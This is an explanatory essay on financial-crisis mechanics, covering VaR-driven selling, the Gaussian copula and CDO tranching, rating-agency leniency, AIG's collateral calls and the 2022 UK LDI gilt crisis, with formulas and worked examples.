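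The trigger was small. The Bank of Japan had raised interest rates, and US employment figures on Friday 2 August were slightly disappointing. Volatility rose and investors faced collateral calls. Japan's securities clearing house increased the margin on purchases of share-index futures by 60% to 80%. Some investors sold unrelated assets to raise the cash, and Bitcoin fell by as much as 20%.

Critics of VaR had described this sequence, in which investors build up large positions in a calm period and sell them when volatility returns. But Aquilina and colleagues do not mention VaR. They write that lenders and clearing houses forced the sales by asking for more collateral. Volatility raises margin requirements much as it raises VaR, so this margin spiral can also force investors with no VaR limit to sell.

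### How much of the selling came from the limits

None of these studies could match banks' trades to the limits their traders faced, so the evidence is indirect. A bank whose VaR exceeds its limit can also hedge, raise the limit or set aside more capital instead of selling. Mizuho's *Market Risk Management*, for example, describes a policy that ties limits to the capital the Japanese bank allots to market risk, so a larger allotment would permit a larger position. The regressions for the investment banks suggest that firms often made some use of these alternatives, since their leverage fell by only about half as much as a strict rule would have required.

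Lenders can produce the same pattern even when banks have no VaR limits. In Adrian and Shin's model, a bank with too much debt is tempted to buy riskier assets because its creditors would bear the worst of the losses. The creditors therefore cap its leverage, and under fairly general conditions they choose the cap that keeps its chance of default constant. When markets become riskier, the creditors lend less, so the bank behaves as if it were following a VaR rule. The fall in leverage in 2008 fits this explanation as well as it fits internal limits, and the early timing favours the creditor explanation.

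Abolishing VaR limits would therefore probably have prevented little of the selling in 2008 or in August 2024. Japan in 2003 is a better case for the critics. The city banks financed themselves largely with deposits, and depositors do not ask for more collateral when bond prices fall. An internal limit was one of the few things that could have forced these banks to sell, and it plausibly caused a substantial part of their sales in August and September. Stop-loss rules would have required some of those sales anyway, but nobody has shown how many.

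## The Gaussian copula and the pricing of mortgage securities

Unlike the funds in Thurner and colleagues' simulation, which shared a correct estimate of value, many investors in the mid-2000s shared one that was badly wrong. They bought securities built from American mortgages, believing that the securities would almost never default, and lost heavily when house prices fell. In *Recipe for Disaster*, an article for *Wired*, the journalist Felix Salmon (2009) described the Gaussian copula, a formula that David Li had brought into credit markets, as instrumental in the losses that brought down the financial system.

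### Pools and tranches

To turn loans into securities, a bank transfers them to a separate company that exists only to own them. The company pays for the loans by selling claims on their payments. It divides these claims into tranches, which bear losses in a fixed order, so some claims are safer than the average loan and others are riskier. The junior tranche bears the first losses, up to a stated limit, and mezzanine tranches bear the next. The senior tranche loses money only when the tranches below it are worth nothing. A collateralised debt obligation (CDO) is a set of tranches on a pool of bonds, loans or other debts.

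Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2009), in *The Economics of Structured Finance*, give an example that pools two bonds, each of which has a 10% chance of defaulting and paying nothing, and otherwise pays $1. The junior tranche pays $1 if neither bond defaults, and the senior tranche pays $1 unless both do. If the defaults are independent, the senior tranche fails 1% of the time and the junior tranche 19%. If the bonds always default together, both tranches fail 10% of the time, so the senior tranche is no safer than either bond.

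A larger pool produces a greater number of safe securities. Suppose three independent bonds, each with a 10% chance of default, are pooled and divided into three tranches. The tranches fail 0.1%, 2.8% and 27.1% of the time, so two of the three are safer than the underlying bonds.

Banks could repeat the process with the riskier tranches. Suppose the junior tranches of two separate two-bond pools each fail 19% of the time, and a bank combines them and divides the result into two new tranches. If the pools are independent, the new senior tranche fails 3.6% of the time. Traders call a CDO built from tranches of other CDOs a CDO-squared. Banks built mortgage CDOs in the same way. They divided pools of mortgages into tranches, put many of the mezzanine tranches into CDOs and divided those again. CDOs built from other structured securities grew from 2.6% of all CDOs by value in 1998 to 55% in 2006.

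### The one-factor Gaussian copula

The value of a senior tranche depends on default correlation, the strength of the loans' tendency to default together. The one-factor Gaussian copula represents this tendency by giving each loan a score:

Xᵢ = √ρ M + √(1 − ρ) Zᵢ

Here M is a common factor, usually interpreted as the state of the economy, and Zᵢ represents risks specific to loan i, such as the borrower's illness or divorce. M and all the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal (or Gaussian) distribution. ρ is the correlation between the scores of any two loans. Defaults are less correlated than the scores.

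A loan defaults if its score falls below N⁻¹(p), where p is its probability of default and N⁻¹ the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. For a p of 5%, the threshold is −1.645. For a given M, the loans are independent of one another, and each defaults with probability

p(M) = N[(N⁻¹(p) − √ρ M) / √(1 − ρ)]

In a very large pool, the borrowers' individual luck averages out, so p(M) is also the share of loans that default. If M is −2, meaning the economy is two standard deviations worse than average, 11% of the loans default when ρ is 0.05 and 26% when ρ is 0.30.

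The probability theorist Oldrich Vasicek worked out the distribution of losses on such a pool in 1987. The formula, which Vasicek (1991) developed further in *Limiting Loan Loss Probability Distribution*, gives the probability that the share of loans in default, L, exceeds some level x:

P(L > x) = 1 − N[(√(1 − ρ) N⁻¹(x) − N⁻¹(p)) / √ρ]

Suppose p is 5% and a tranche loses money once more than 20% of the loans default. If ρ is 0.05, the expression in square brackets is (0.975 × −0.842 + 1.645)/0.224, or 3.69, and the chance of a loss is about 0.01%. If ρ is 0.30, the expression is 1.72 and the chance is about 4.3%. On average 5% of the loans default in both cases, but the tranche is almost 400 times as likely to lose money when ρ is 0.30.

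### What Li added

Vasicek's formula covers only whether each loan defaults within a single period. CreditMetrics, a system for measuring credit risk that J.P. Morgan introduced in 1997, was also limited to a single period. In *On Default Correlation*, Li (2000) instead modelled how long each borrower would take to default. Li considered it arbitrary to measure correlation over one year, and gave the example of a married couple, both aged 50. Whether one of them dies within a year has little to do with whether the other does, but both will almost certainly die within 100 years.

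The example reflects Li's training as an actuary. Donald MacKenzie and Taylor Spears interviewed 114 people in the credit markets about the formula. Their paper, *The Formula That Killed Wall Street* (2013), traces Li's idea to actuaries who were valuing pensions for couples. People are more likely to die soon after losing a spouse, and the actuaries modelled this with a copula, a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one. Accounting for this effect lowered the value of a joint pension by about 5%.

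Li first used the market prices of a company's debt to estimate its chance of defaulting by each future date. He then drew a set of correlated normal scores, one for each company, and converted each score into a default date. A score at the 5th percentile, for example, becomes the date by which the company has a 5% chance of defaulting. For a company with a constant default rate of 0.1 a year, that is about six months away. Repeating the draw many thousands of times lets a bank value any contract that depends on which companies default and when. One of Li's examples is a contract that pays $1 if any of five companies defaults within two years. It is worth $0.58 if their defaults are independent and $0.16 if they always default together.

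Li made modest claims for the method. He warned that each company's default probability does not determine how the companies will default together, so the problem has "no unique solution", and he listed other copulas besides the normal one. He also proved that CreditMetrics already used a normal copula without calling it that. All the paper's examples concern companies rather than mortgages.

### How small errors grow in a CDO of tranches

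Coval and colleagues simulated 40 pools of 100 bonds to measure the effect of errors in the inputs. Each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years, and investors recovered half of its value if it did. The mezzanine tranche of each pool bore losses between 6% and 12% of the pool. It failed about 2% of the time, so it received the lowest investment-grade rating. Coval and colleagues then combined the 40 mezzanine tranches into a CDO-squared and divided it into tranches at the same loss levels. The new mezzanine tranche received the highest rating, AAA.

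If the bonds' true probability of default was 7.5% instead of 5%, the bonds themselves stayed in the BB range, just below investment grade, but the AAA tranche of the CDO-squared dropped to the BBB range. At 10%, that tranche lost half of its expected payoff and fell off the bottom of the rating scale. The senior tranche of an ordinary CDO lost only 0.01% of its expected payoff from the same error. Tripling the correlation from 0.20 to 0.60 cost the mezzanine tranche of the CDO-squared a quarter of its expected payoff. (These correlations are not on the same scale as ρ. The failure rates that Coval and colleagues report match a ρ of about 0.04, the square of 0.20.)

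The simulation probably understates the danger for mortgages, because it treats the 40 pools as independent even when correlation within each pool rises. Pools of American mortgages all depended on American house prices. Suppose that 40 large pools each have a tranche like the one in the earlier example, with a 4.3% chance of a loss. If the pools are independent, the chance that more than ten of the 40 tranches lose money is less than one in a million. If the same M drives all the pools, the tranches all lose money together, and the chance is 4.3%. Pooling these tranches and dividing them into new ones then offers little protection.

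An index of 20 BBB-rated tranches of subprime mortgages (loans to borrowers with poor credit) from around the start of 2007 behaved much more like the second case. By August 2008 the index had fallen from a high of about 98 cents on the dollar to about 5. At that average price, at most one of the 20 tranches could still have been worth its full value.

Even accurate probabilities would not have been enough to price a tranche. In the earlier example with a ρ of 0.30, the tranche loses money only when M is below −1.72, which means a severe recession. Investors especially dislike losing money then, because their other investments are also doing badly. They should therefore demand a higher yield than on a company bond that is just as likely to default but may do so in any year. Ratings measure how likely or how large a loss is, but not whether it will come in a recession. Coval and colleagues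 argue that investors therefore mistook a slightly higher yield on AAA tranches for a bargain.

### The correlation losses of May 2005

Two years before the mortgage crisis, traders in CDOs of company debt lost money on a trade that was meant to be hedged. Investment banks had sold clients products that mimicked mezzanine tranches. In effect, the clients were insuring the banks against losses on those tranches. The banks ended up with more of this insurance than they wanted, so they sold similar insurance to hedge funds. The funds paid for it by insuring other investors against losses on junior tranches, which brought in more than the mezzanine insurance cost. The funds sized the two positions so that a general change in companies' creditworthiness would have little effect on their combined value.

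Trouble at one or two companies could still hurt the funds, because a single default damages the junior tranche but barely affects the mezzanine one. On 5 May 2005 the rating agency Standard & Poor's cut General Motors and Ford to below investment grade. *A device for being able to book P&L* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013) reports traders' accounts of what happened next. A large hedge fund closed its position by buying insurance on junior tranches, which made that insurance more expensive, and selling insurance on mezzanine tranches, which made that insurance cheaper. Both price changes hurt funds with the same position, and when those funds tried to exit too, prices moved further.

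Several hedge funds and some banks suffered large losses. On some days, no correlation could make the standard Gaussian copula model reproduce the prices at which tranches were trading.

This was a crowded trade like LTCM's, and it can be explained without assuming blind faith in the formula. A banker told the *Financial Times* at the time that people had thought the models "almost infallible". But a trader whom MacKenzie and Spears interviewed in January 2007 said that nobody was stupid enough to think the hedge would work if anything else changed. The trader may have been speaking with hindsight, but by 2005 many firms were trading on changes in correlation, so they must have known that correlation could change.

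The episode showed traders the dangers of crowding and unstable correlations, but it gave them little reason to doubt the figures for mortgage defaults, and most banks kept using the same model.

### Why banks kept a model they distrusted

MacKenzie and Spears interviewed eight modellers before the crisis began in the summer of 2007. Five gave an opinion of the Gaussian copula, and four of those were critical, including three who had helped to develop it. The most common complaint was that traders had to assume a higher correlation for the most senior tranche than for the mezzanine ones to match market prices, when a pool should have one correlation for all its tranches. One modeller called the formula "an elaborate interpolation" rather than a model.

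Banks kept using the Gaussian copula partly because it gave traders at different firms a common way to compare CDOs and negotiate trades. CDOs with different loans and maturities are hard to compare by price, so traders ran the formula backwards to find the correlation that each price implied, and compared the correlations. A hedge fund manager explained that two firms might agree on a correlation of 12% in the evening and work out the price the next morning, after the market had moved. This worked only if both firms used the same formula. Even then, two banks' software might value the same tranche at yield premiums of 0.99% and 1.01%, a difference large enough to spoil a deal.

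Traders' pay gave banks a stronger reason to keep the formula. Most contracts lasted between five and ten years, and traders wanted the whole expected profit to count towards their bonus for the year they made the deal. After the energy company Enron went bankrupt in 2001, auditors became stricter about this and wanted a valuation based on observable figures and a position that looked properly hedged. In practice, they accepted a correlation as "observed" if a bank had derived it from market prices with the standard formula. One modeller told MacKenzie and Spears that a model's most important role in an investment bank was as "a device for being able to book P&L", or profit and loss.

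A bank with a better model would have gained little from it. While other firms still used the Gaussian copula to set prices, the better model's hedges could have lost money for years. The bank's accountants also compared its valuations with other banks' and were satisfied if they were close to the average. Every month a service called Totem asked banks to price a list of imaginary CDOs and told them what other banks had answered. J.P. Morgan's modellers had developed the version of the formula that became standard, but the bank adopted it for its own valuations only about a year later, because everyone else was using it.

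### Whether the formula caused the crisis

The worst losses mostly fell outside the bank departments that used the formula most. Those departments traded CDOs of company debt and sometimes lost about $1bn, which a large bank could survive. On CDOs built from mortgage and other asset-backed securities, Citigroup lost $34bn, the insurer AIG $33bn, Merrill Lynch $26bn and UBS $22bn. Other departments usually handled these CDOs, and many did little modelling of their own. When MacKenzie asked a senior figure at a firm that managed such CDOs which correlation model it had used, he got only a blank stare; the firm had relied on the rating agencies.

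The rating agencies used Gaussian copulas, but mainly the single-period kind that predated Li's paper. Standard & Poor's switched to Li's approach only in December 2005, and Fitch kept its older model. MacKenzie and Spears therefore conclude that Salmon was wrong to focus on Li. Many of their interviewees had a motive to blame others because they worked on the derivatives desks that used the formula most, but the size of the losses elsewhere supports their account.

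The older idea of the normal copula is harder to acquit, because the agencies' ratings depended on it. Mortgage tranches could have looked too safe because the formula had the wrong shape, because users put the wrong numbers into it, or because they profited from a flattering result. The earlier example gives an idea of how much the shape and the numbers matter:

| Shape of the distribution | Probability of default, p | Correlation, ρ | Chance that over 20% of loans default |
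|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5% | 0.05 | 0.01% |
| Normal | 5% | 0.30 | 4.3% |
| t, four degrees of freedom | 5% | 0.05 | 4.7% |
| Normal | 10% | 0.05 | 2.0% |
| Normal | 10% | 0.30 | 14.6% |

The normal copula makes it very unlikely that a large share of the loans will default together. Before the crisis, one hedge-fund modeller was experimenting with a copula based on the t distribution, which makes extreme outcomes more common. In the table, this change raises the chance of a loss from 0.01% to 4.7%. But the normal copula gives almost the same probability if ρ is 0.30, so a cautious user could have compensated by assuming a higher correlation.

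The input data were a worse problem than the formula, since no choice of formula would have corrected them. Records of subprime mortgage securities went back only to the 1990s and covered a period of almost continuously rising house prices with one mild recession. Subprime lending grew from $97bn in 1996 to about $600bn in 2006 while borrowers became less creditworthy, so even accurate records of the early loans would have been a poor guide to the later ones. In March 2007 Fitch told an investment firm that its own model would break down completely if house prices fell by 1% or 2% for an extended period.

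The correlations were guesses. In 2001 Standard & Poor's assumed a correlation of 0.3 between mortgage securities of the same type, the same figure it used for companies in one industry. But a company can fail through its own bad luck, whereas pooling mortgages averages out most of the bad luck of individual borrowers. The tranches are therefore exposed mostly to the common factor, and tranches of similar pools tend to fail together. A correlation that may have been reasonable for companies was far too low for tranches.

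Better estimates would have helped, but banks had a strong incentive to find whatever errors remained. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so a bank could profit by obtaining an AAA rating for the riskiest pool that would qualify. Two people interviewed by MacKenzie and Spears had used optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding securities that still allowed a large enough AAA tranche. High yields usually mean that investors see a high risk, so these programs tended to pick securities whose risk the agencies' models understated. As Jorion pointed out, LTCM's method of choosing trades had a similar bias, but it was unintentional.

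The demand for CDOs also made the mortgages riskier. CDO managers displaced the traditional buyers of mezzanine mortgage tranches, who had examined the underlying loans closely. Lenders then had less reason to be careful, and the historical default rates became even less relevant.

Goldman Sachs came through the crisis almost unscathed. MacKenzie and Spears suggest that this may be partly because it estimated default probabilities and correlations for mortgage CDOs from market prices instead of past defaults, so its estimates could worsen as soon as other investors became worried. Goldman began to leave the subprime market late in 2006 and bet against it. MacKenzie and Spears could not confirm the connection, because lawsuits against Goldman prevented them from interviewing the people involved.

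## Rating agencies as a shared source of credit judgements

Many investors who bought mortgage CDOs had no model of their own and relied on credit ratings. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch dominated the ratings business. Moody's alone rated $4.7tn of mortgage securities and $736bn of CDOs between 2000 and 2007, according to *Credit Ratings and the Financial Crisis*, a staff report for the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up. The banks that issued the securities paid for the ratings.

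### How ratings became rules

A rating is an opinion about whether a borrower will repay, but American regulators gave ratings legal force. In 1936 the supervisor of national banks barred those banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began to use ratings from approved agencies to set capital requirements for securities dealers. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2010) describes how, by the 2000s, capital requirements for banks, insurers and dealers depended on the ratings of the assets they held. Pension funds faced limits on what they could buy, and money market funds had to hold highly rated securities.

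Under a rule that US bank regulators adopted in 2001, the minimum capital for a tranche depended on its rating:

| Rating of a $100m holding | Minimum capital |
|---|---|
| AAA or AA | $1.6m |
| A | $4m |
| BBB | $8m |
| BB | $16m |

A bank usually needed $4m of capital to hold $100m of ordinary mortgages but only $1.6m to hold $100m of AAA tranches, so it could more than halve its requirement by exchanging its mortgages for AAA tranches of similar ones. If a tranche was then downgraded to BB, $1.6m of capital was enough to hold only $10m of it.

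Private contracts also relied on ratings. Many investment mandates set a minimum rating, and some derivative contracts required a firm to post more collateral if an agency downgraded it. The prospectus for a CDO typically made the sale conditional on particular ratings from named agencies.

These rules do not fully explain the demand for AAA securities. Benmelech and Dlugosz note that AA tranches were almost as safe, judging by past default rates, and that money market funds could buy them too, yet banks created few of them. Investors may have assumed that AAA meant riskless.

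### How an agency rated a mortgage CDO

An agency first estimated how much a pool of mortgages would lose, which depended heavily on house prices, and how large a loss each tranche had to withstand to earn a given rating. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012) cites a 2005 Lehman Brothers study of the BBB tranches in new subprime pools. Lehman judged that these tranches had enough protection only if house prices rose by between 5% and 8% a year throughout the life of the loans. If growth slowed to 5% by the end of 2005, the tranches risked a downgrade.

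When a bank put such tranches into a CDO, the agency generally judged their quality by their existing ratings rather than re-examining the mortgages. It converted each rating into a probability of default, then made assumptions about how much investors would recover after a default and how far defaults would coincide. Any error in the tranches' ratings therefore carried over into the CDO's rating.

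S&P and Fitch simulated the defaults with a Gaussian copula. Moody's mainly used a simpler method, which Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012) explain in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*. It replaced the bonds in the pool with a smaller number of imaginary, independent bonds. This number, D, was the pool's diversity score. If each imaginary bond defaults with probability p, the probability of exactly j defaults is

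P(j) = [D! / (j!(D − j)!)] pʲ(1 − p)ᴰ⁻ʲ

Moody's multiplied the probability of each possible number of defaults by the loss that number would cause the tranche, added up the results to get the expected loss, and looked up the matching rating in a table.

The diversity score could matter more than the quality of the bonds. Suppose that p, the chance that each bond defaults, is 5%, and that a tranche loses money once more than 20% of the pool defaults. The chance of a loss is 0.26% with a score of 20, 2.3% with a score of 5, and 5% if the bonds can only default together.

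Early mortgage CDOs also held securities backed by other kinds of debt, so assuming a low correlation among their holdings was reasonable. After 2002, subprime mortgages came to dominate them, and the agencies began to give CDOs credit for spreading their holdings across issuers. Cordell and colleagues object that this added little diversity. The agencies already rewarded issuers for mixing loans from different regions within each pool, and issuers sold the loans soon after making them, so one issuer's pool looked much like another's from the same year.

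Griffin and Tang (2009) note in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* that the agencies let banks use their rating software free of charge, so a bank could work out the likely rating before asking for it. The bank could then change the pool or the size of the tranches until the software produced the rating it wanted. MacKenzie and Spears heard about optimisation programs that automated this search.

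As a result, securities with the same rating could carry very different risks. According to Cordell and colleagues, an average AAA tranche of a subprime pool would lose nothing until losses on the mortgages reached 23%. The BBB tranches would be worthless at about 8%, and so would every tranche of a CDO made up entirely of them, even the AAA one. At the start of 2007 analysts generally expected losses of 3% to 5%. Losses of roughly twice that could wipe out an AAA investor in the CDO while an AAA investor in the mortgage pool lost nothing.

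### Downgrades and losses

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006 later lost that rating. Benmelech and Dlugosz counted 36,346 tranches of all kinds that Moody's downgraded in 2007 and 2008, nearly a third of them from AAA. The cuts were also unusually deep, averaging 5.6 steps on Moody's scale in the first nine months of 2008, compared with 2.5 in 2006.

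Mortgage CDOs performed worst. Cordell and colleagues identified 727 CDOs of mortgage and other asset-backed securities, issued between 1999 and 2007 and totalling $641bn. They estimated that write-downs would reach $420bn, or 65% of the total, and 71% of those write-downs had already happened.

Investors in these CDOs had often bet on the same bonds. Cordell and colleagues found that $64bn of BBB subprime bonds became $140bn of CDO collateral. This was possible because a CDO could sell a credit default swap, which insures the buyer against losses on a bond, without owning the bond, so several CDOs could insure the same one. Banks also put most of the lower-rated CDO tranches into other CDOs. A single mistaken mortgage rating could therefore cause losses in many deals.

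### Mistaken or lenient?

The agencies defended themselves by saying that they had made an honest mistake that almost everyone shared. In October 2008 Deven Sharma, the president of S&P, told Congress that virtually nobody, including regulators and investors, had foreseen the collapse. Moody's chief credit officer for structured finance said in *Testimony of Nicolas Weill* (2010) that the agency had believed in early 2007 that the mortgage securities it rated had enough protection.

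The forecasts of 3% to 5% support this defence because they show that other analysts also expected modest losses. But the views of investors who relied on ratings are hardly independent evidence. Insurance Journal (2011) also reported that a Senate investigation had found internal documents in which staff at Moody's and S&P warned about the mortgage market, and that the agencies had failed to act on these warnings.

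The agencies had reasons to be lenient. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3bn in 2002 to over $6bn in 2007, mostly from rating complex securities. A bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. Eric Kolchinsky, a former Moody's manager, told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that he had been able to refuse only one mortgage CDO, and that the banker then got two AAA ratings by bringing in another agency.

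Griffin and Tang used data on 916 CDOs of all kinds to test whether S&P followed its own model. The model's results were close to those of a simple Gaussian copula simulation. But for 84% of the CDOs, S&P approved a larger AAA tranche than the model allowed. Across the whole sample, the difference averaged 12.1% of the deal.

The adjustments were largest where the model was least favourable. In the fifth of deals with the smallest AAA tranches under the model, it allowed 42.6% of the deal to be AAA, and S&P approved 69.4%. In the fifth with the largest, S&P approved 85.3%, almost exactly what the model allowed. Griffin and Tang found that experienced managers, insurance or extra collateral could not justify the adjustments. The published version of the paper (Griffin and Tang, 2012) reports that deals with larger adjustments suffered worse downgrades, when they should have held up well if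 analysts had been correcting for strengths that the model missed.

The adjustments also made the deals look more alike than they did under the model alone. Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) found nearly uniform structures in a sample of 3,912 CDO tranches, although those CDOs held corporate loans. In their later paper, they write that issuers typically made 70% to 85% of a deal AAA, whatever the underlying loans. A mistake in a rating model would then recur in one deal after another.

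Competition between the agencies may explain much of the leniency. In a revised version of their paper, Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) compared the assumptions that Moody's and S&P made about the same 716 CDOs. The agencies' default correlations differed by 57.2% on average and their default probabilities by 30.3%. Yet when both agencies rated a tranche and one gave it AAA, the other nearly always did too. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P raised the size it allowed by about 7%. When S&P's model allowed the larger tranche by the same margin, Moody's raised its size by 3.5%.

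A different explanation is that issuers picked the most generous agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found some support for this, because tranches with only one rating were more likely to be downgraded. Griffin and colleagues found the reverse for CDOs, where AAA tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by one. Their evidence is stronger on this point, since Benmelech and Dlugosz's study stopped in January 2008, before most of the downgrades. More than 80% of the tranches in it had at least two ratings, so picking a single lenient agency could explain only a small part of the failure.

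Investors would still have lost heavily if the agencies had applied their models more strictly. If 75% of a CDO is AAA and the deal loses 65% of its value, the average loss estimated by Cordell and colleagues, the lower tranches absorb the first 25 points and the AAA tranche bears the other 40, or 53% of its value. If the agency had made the AAA tranche 12 points smaller, removing the average adjustment found by Griffin and Tang, the tranche would still have lost 44%. This is only a rough guide, because Griffin and Tang's average covers CDOs of all kinds, but it suggests that the models' inputs did more damage than the adjustments.

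Commercial pressure may have affected the inputs too. Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, compared two departments of the same agency. The department that issued new ratings made more favourable assumptions than the department that monitored existing deals, which had different financial incentives. The collapse of the market in 2007 did not explain the gap. The agencies probably did believe that house prices would not fall nationally, but this belief does not account for all of their optimism.

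### From a downgrade to a collateral call

On 10 July 2007 Moody's downgraded 399 subprime mortgage securities issued in 2006. When an agency cut a bond like these from BBB to BB, a fund that could hold only investment-grade securities had to sell it. The minimum capital a bank had to hold against the bond doubled. A CDO that owned the bond might have to count it at less than face value when checking whether its pool still covered the senior tranche. Under many contracts, senior investors could order the whole pool sold if it fell too far short. The agency also had to review the CDO's own rating, and a downgrade there set off the same process among the CDO's investors.

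HousingWire reports that the Senate investigators blamed mass downgrades for triggering the collapse of the markets in mortgage securities and CDOs. This probably overstates their role, because prices of BBB subprime tranches had already fallen sharply in February 2007. But the downgrades forced action from investors who could otherwise have ignored those prices.

The insurer AIG had sold credit default swaps on almost $80bn of the most senior tranches of mortgage CDOs. Its high credit rating let it do this without posting much collateral at the start. But it had to post more if the tranches' market value fell by more than an agreed amount, which shrank if the agencies downgraded AIG. In late July 2007 Goldman Sachs demanded $1.8bn in collateral. AIG disputed the valuation and posted $450m in August, but the demands kept growing over the next year.

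On 15 September 2008, when AIG was least able to borrow, all three agencies downgraded it, so it had to find more than $10bn of additional collateral. It did not have the cash, and the next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85bn. Falling market prices had caused most of the earlier collateral calls, and AIG was also losing cash on a separate business that lent out securities and invested the proceeds in mortgage bonds.

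### What a common supplier adds to a common formula

A downgrade changes a security's official risk for every holder on the same day, whereas banks that share a formula can feed it different estimates and act on the results at different times. A capital rule or mandate can force holders to sell even if they think the agency is wrong.

A shared supplier can also hide disagreement. Traders who used the Gaussian copula quoted correlations to one another, so they could see that they disagreed. Moody's and S&P also disagreed widely about correlation, but a buyer who saw AAA from both would have taken the second rating as confirmation of the first.

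The agencies rated both the securities and the companies that insured them. An investor who distrusted the AAA rating of a CDO could buy protection from AIG, but would then depend on AIG's rating. A fall in house prices could undermine both ratings, so the insurance was weakest when the investor needed it.

Finally, when ratings fail, investors who relied on them cannot judge which securities are cheap. Issuers sold 47,055 new structured tranches in 2006 but only 6,644 in the first nine months of 2008, a collapse that Benmelech and Dlugosz attribute to investors' loss of confidence in ratings. An investor with an independent model might have bought downgraded tranches once their prices fell below its own valuation. Investors who had relied on the agencies had no valuation of their own, so forced sellers had fewer potential buyers.

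## Collateral calls on UK pension funds in 2022

In late September 2022, funds that managed money for UK pension schemes had to sell UK government bonds (gilts) to meet collateral calls. Gilts carry almost no risk of default, unlike the mortgage securities of 2007, and most of the pension schemes were financially healthy. The funds had to sell because they had bought gilts with borrowed money and could not get cash from the schemes in time.

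### Hedging a pension promise

A defined-benefit pension scheme promises its members a set income in retirement, which usually rises with inflation. The cost of the promise today depends heavily on interest rates. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) gives the example of a scheme that must pay £100 in today's money in 40 years. If inflation is 2% a year and the interest rate is 3%, the scheme needs £100 × (1.02/1.03)⁴⁰, or about £68, now. If the interest rate falls to 2.5%, it needs about £82.

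The scheme can protect itself by buying long-dated gilts, which also gain value when interest rates fall. But a scheme with a deficit cannot afford enough of them, and it may want to keep some money in shares to try to close the gap. More than 40% of UK defined-benefit schemes were in deficit in August 2021, according to a letter to Parliament from Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England. Such schemes can use liability-driven investment (LDI) to hold bonds and derivatives that match the value of their future pensions, often with leverage.

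LDI funds get most of this leverage from repos and interest-rate swaps. In a repo, the fund sells gilts to a bank and agrees to buy them back later at a slightly higher price, which works like a loan secured on the gilts. The fund spends the cash on more gilts. If gilt prices fall, the bank demands more collateral. In an interest-rate swap, the fund receives a fixed rate and pays a floating one, much as if it had borrowed at a floating rate to buy a bond. When market interest rates rise, the swap loses value and the fund has to post collateral.

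Swaps used to be more common, but repo became cheaper as margin requirements on swaps tightened. Henning, Jurkatis and colleagues report in *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* that LDI and pension funds had £205bn of net repo borrowing and £167bn of interest-rate swaps on 22 September 2022.

### Why so many schemes chose the same hedge

Accounting rules gave schemes a common reason to hedge. Chen and Kemp (2023), in *Lessons from the United Kingdom's Liability-Driven Investment (LDI) Crisis*, explain that changes to the accounting standards FRS17 and IAS19 made companies report pension deficits on their balance sheets, using market interest rates. A fall in rates could then damage a company's accounts decades before the pensions were due. Most employers also closed their schemes to new members, and the closed schemes took less risk. Shares fell from about 61% of defined-benefit schemes'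 assets in 2006 to about 20% in 2022.

Long-term interest rates fell for most of this period, so the hedge made money. Asset managers sold it widely and set up pooled funds, in which many small schemes could invest together. The liabilities hedged this way grew from £400bn in 2011 to £1.5tn in 2020, and three managers ran about 70% of the market.

Funds and supervisors also prepared for similar shocks. LDI funds typically held enough spare capital to absorb a rise in yields of about one percentage point, according to Wilkins (2024), in *Financial Stability and Monetary Policy*. In 2018 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee tested whether large schemes could meet collateral calls if yields rose by up to one point. A rise of that size seemed a cautious assumption, because long-term gilt yields had not risen by more than 0.29 points in a day since at least 2000. But the test covered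 derivatives and not repo, and it left out pooled funds.

### What a one-point rise in yields does

Suppose an LDI fund has £100 of capital from a pension scheme and £200 of repo borrowing, and owns £300 of gilts with a duration of 20 years. Duration measures how sensitive a bond's price is to its yield. At 20 years, a one-point rise in yields lowers the price by about 20%, so the fund loses £60 and its leverage doubles:

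| | Before | After yields rise | If the fund then sells £120 of gilts | If the scheme instead pays in £40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gilts | £300 | £240 | £120 | £240 |
| Repo borrowing | £200 | £200 | £80 | £160 |
| Capital | £100 | £40 | £40 | £80 |
| Leverage | 3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The fund can return to leverage of 3 on its own by selling half of its remaining gilts, but that leaves the scheme with half the hedge if yields fall again. A payment of £40 from the scheme would also return leverage to 3, and it would preserve the hedge. If the fund does neither and yields rise by another point, it loses £48, which wipes out its capital.

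The scheme itself may have gained. Suppose it owes pensions worth £400, also with a duration of 20 years, and has £200 in shares and other assets besides its £100 in the LDI fund, which leaves a deficit of £100. The rise in yields reduces the value of the pensions by £80 and the scheme's stake in the fund by £60. If its other assets hold their value, the deficit shrinks to £80, even though the scheme now has to find £40 in cash quickly.

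Many funds had less leverage than this. *Fire sales of safe assets* (Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker, 2024) estimates that leverage across the LDI funds in its sample was 1.9 at the start of September 2022 and reached about 2.8 during the crisis.

### From 23 September to 14 October

On Friday 23 September, the government announced a "mini-budget" with £45bn of unfunded tax cuts and no assessment by the official fiscal watchdog. Long-term gilt yields rose by 0.3 percentage points that day, and 30-year yields rose by another 0.5 on Monday. LDI managers told the Bank of England that they might soon have to sell at least £50bn of long-dated gilts, in a market that normally traded £12bn a day.

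Yields fell on Tuesday morning but had risen 0.67 percentage points by the evening. Managers then warned that several funds would probably owe more than they owned and have to start winding up the next day. Their banks would then probably have sold the gilts they held as collateral.

By 28 September, 30-year gilts had fallen in price by 24% and 30-year inflation-linked gilts by 38%, according to Wilkins. A fund with leverage of 3 that held only inflation-linked gilts of this kind would have lost all its capital.

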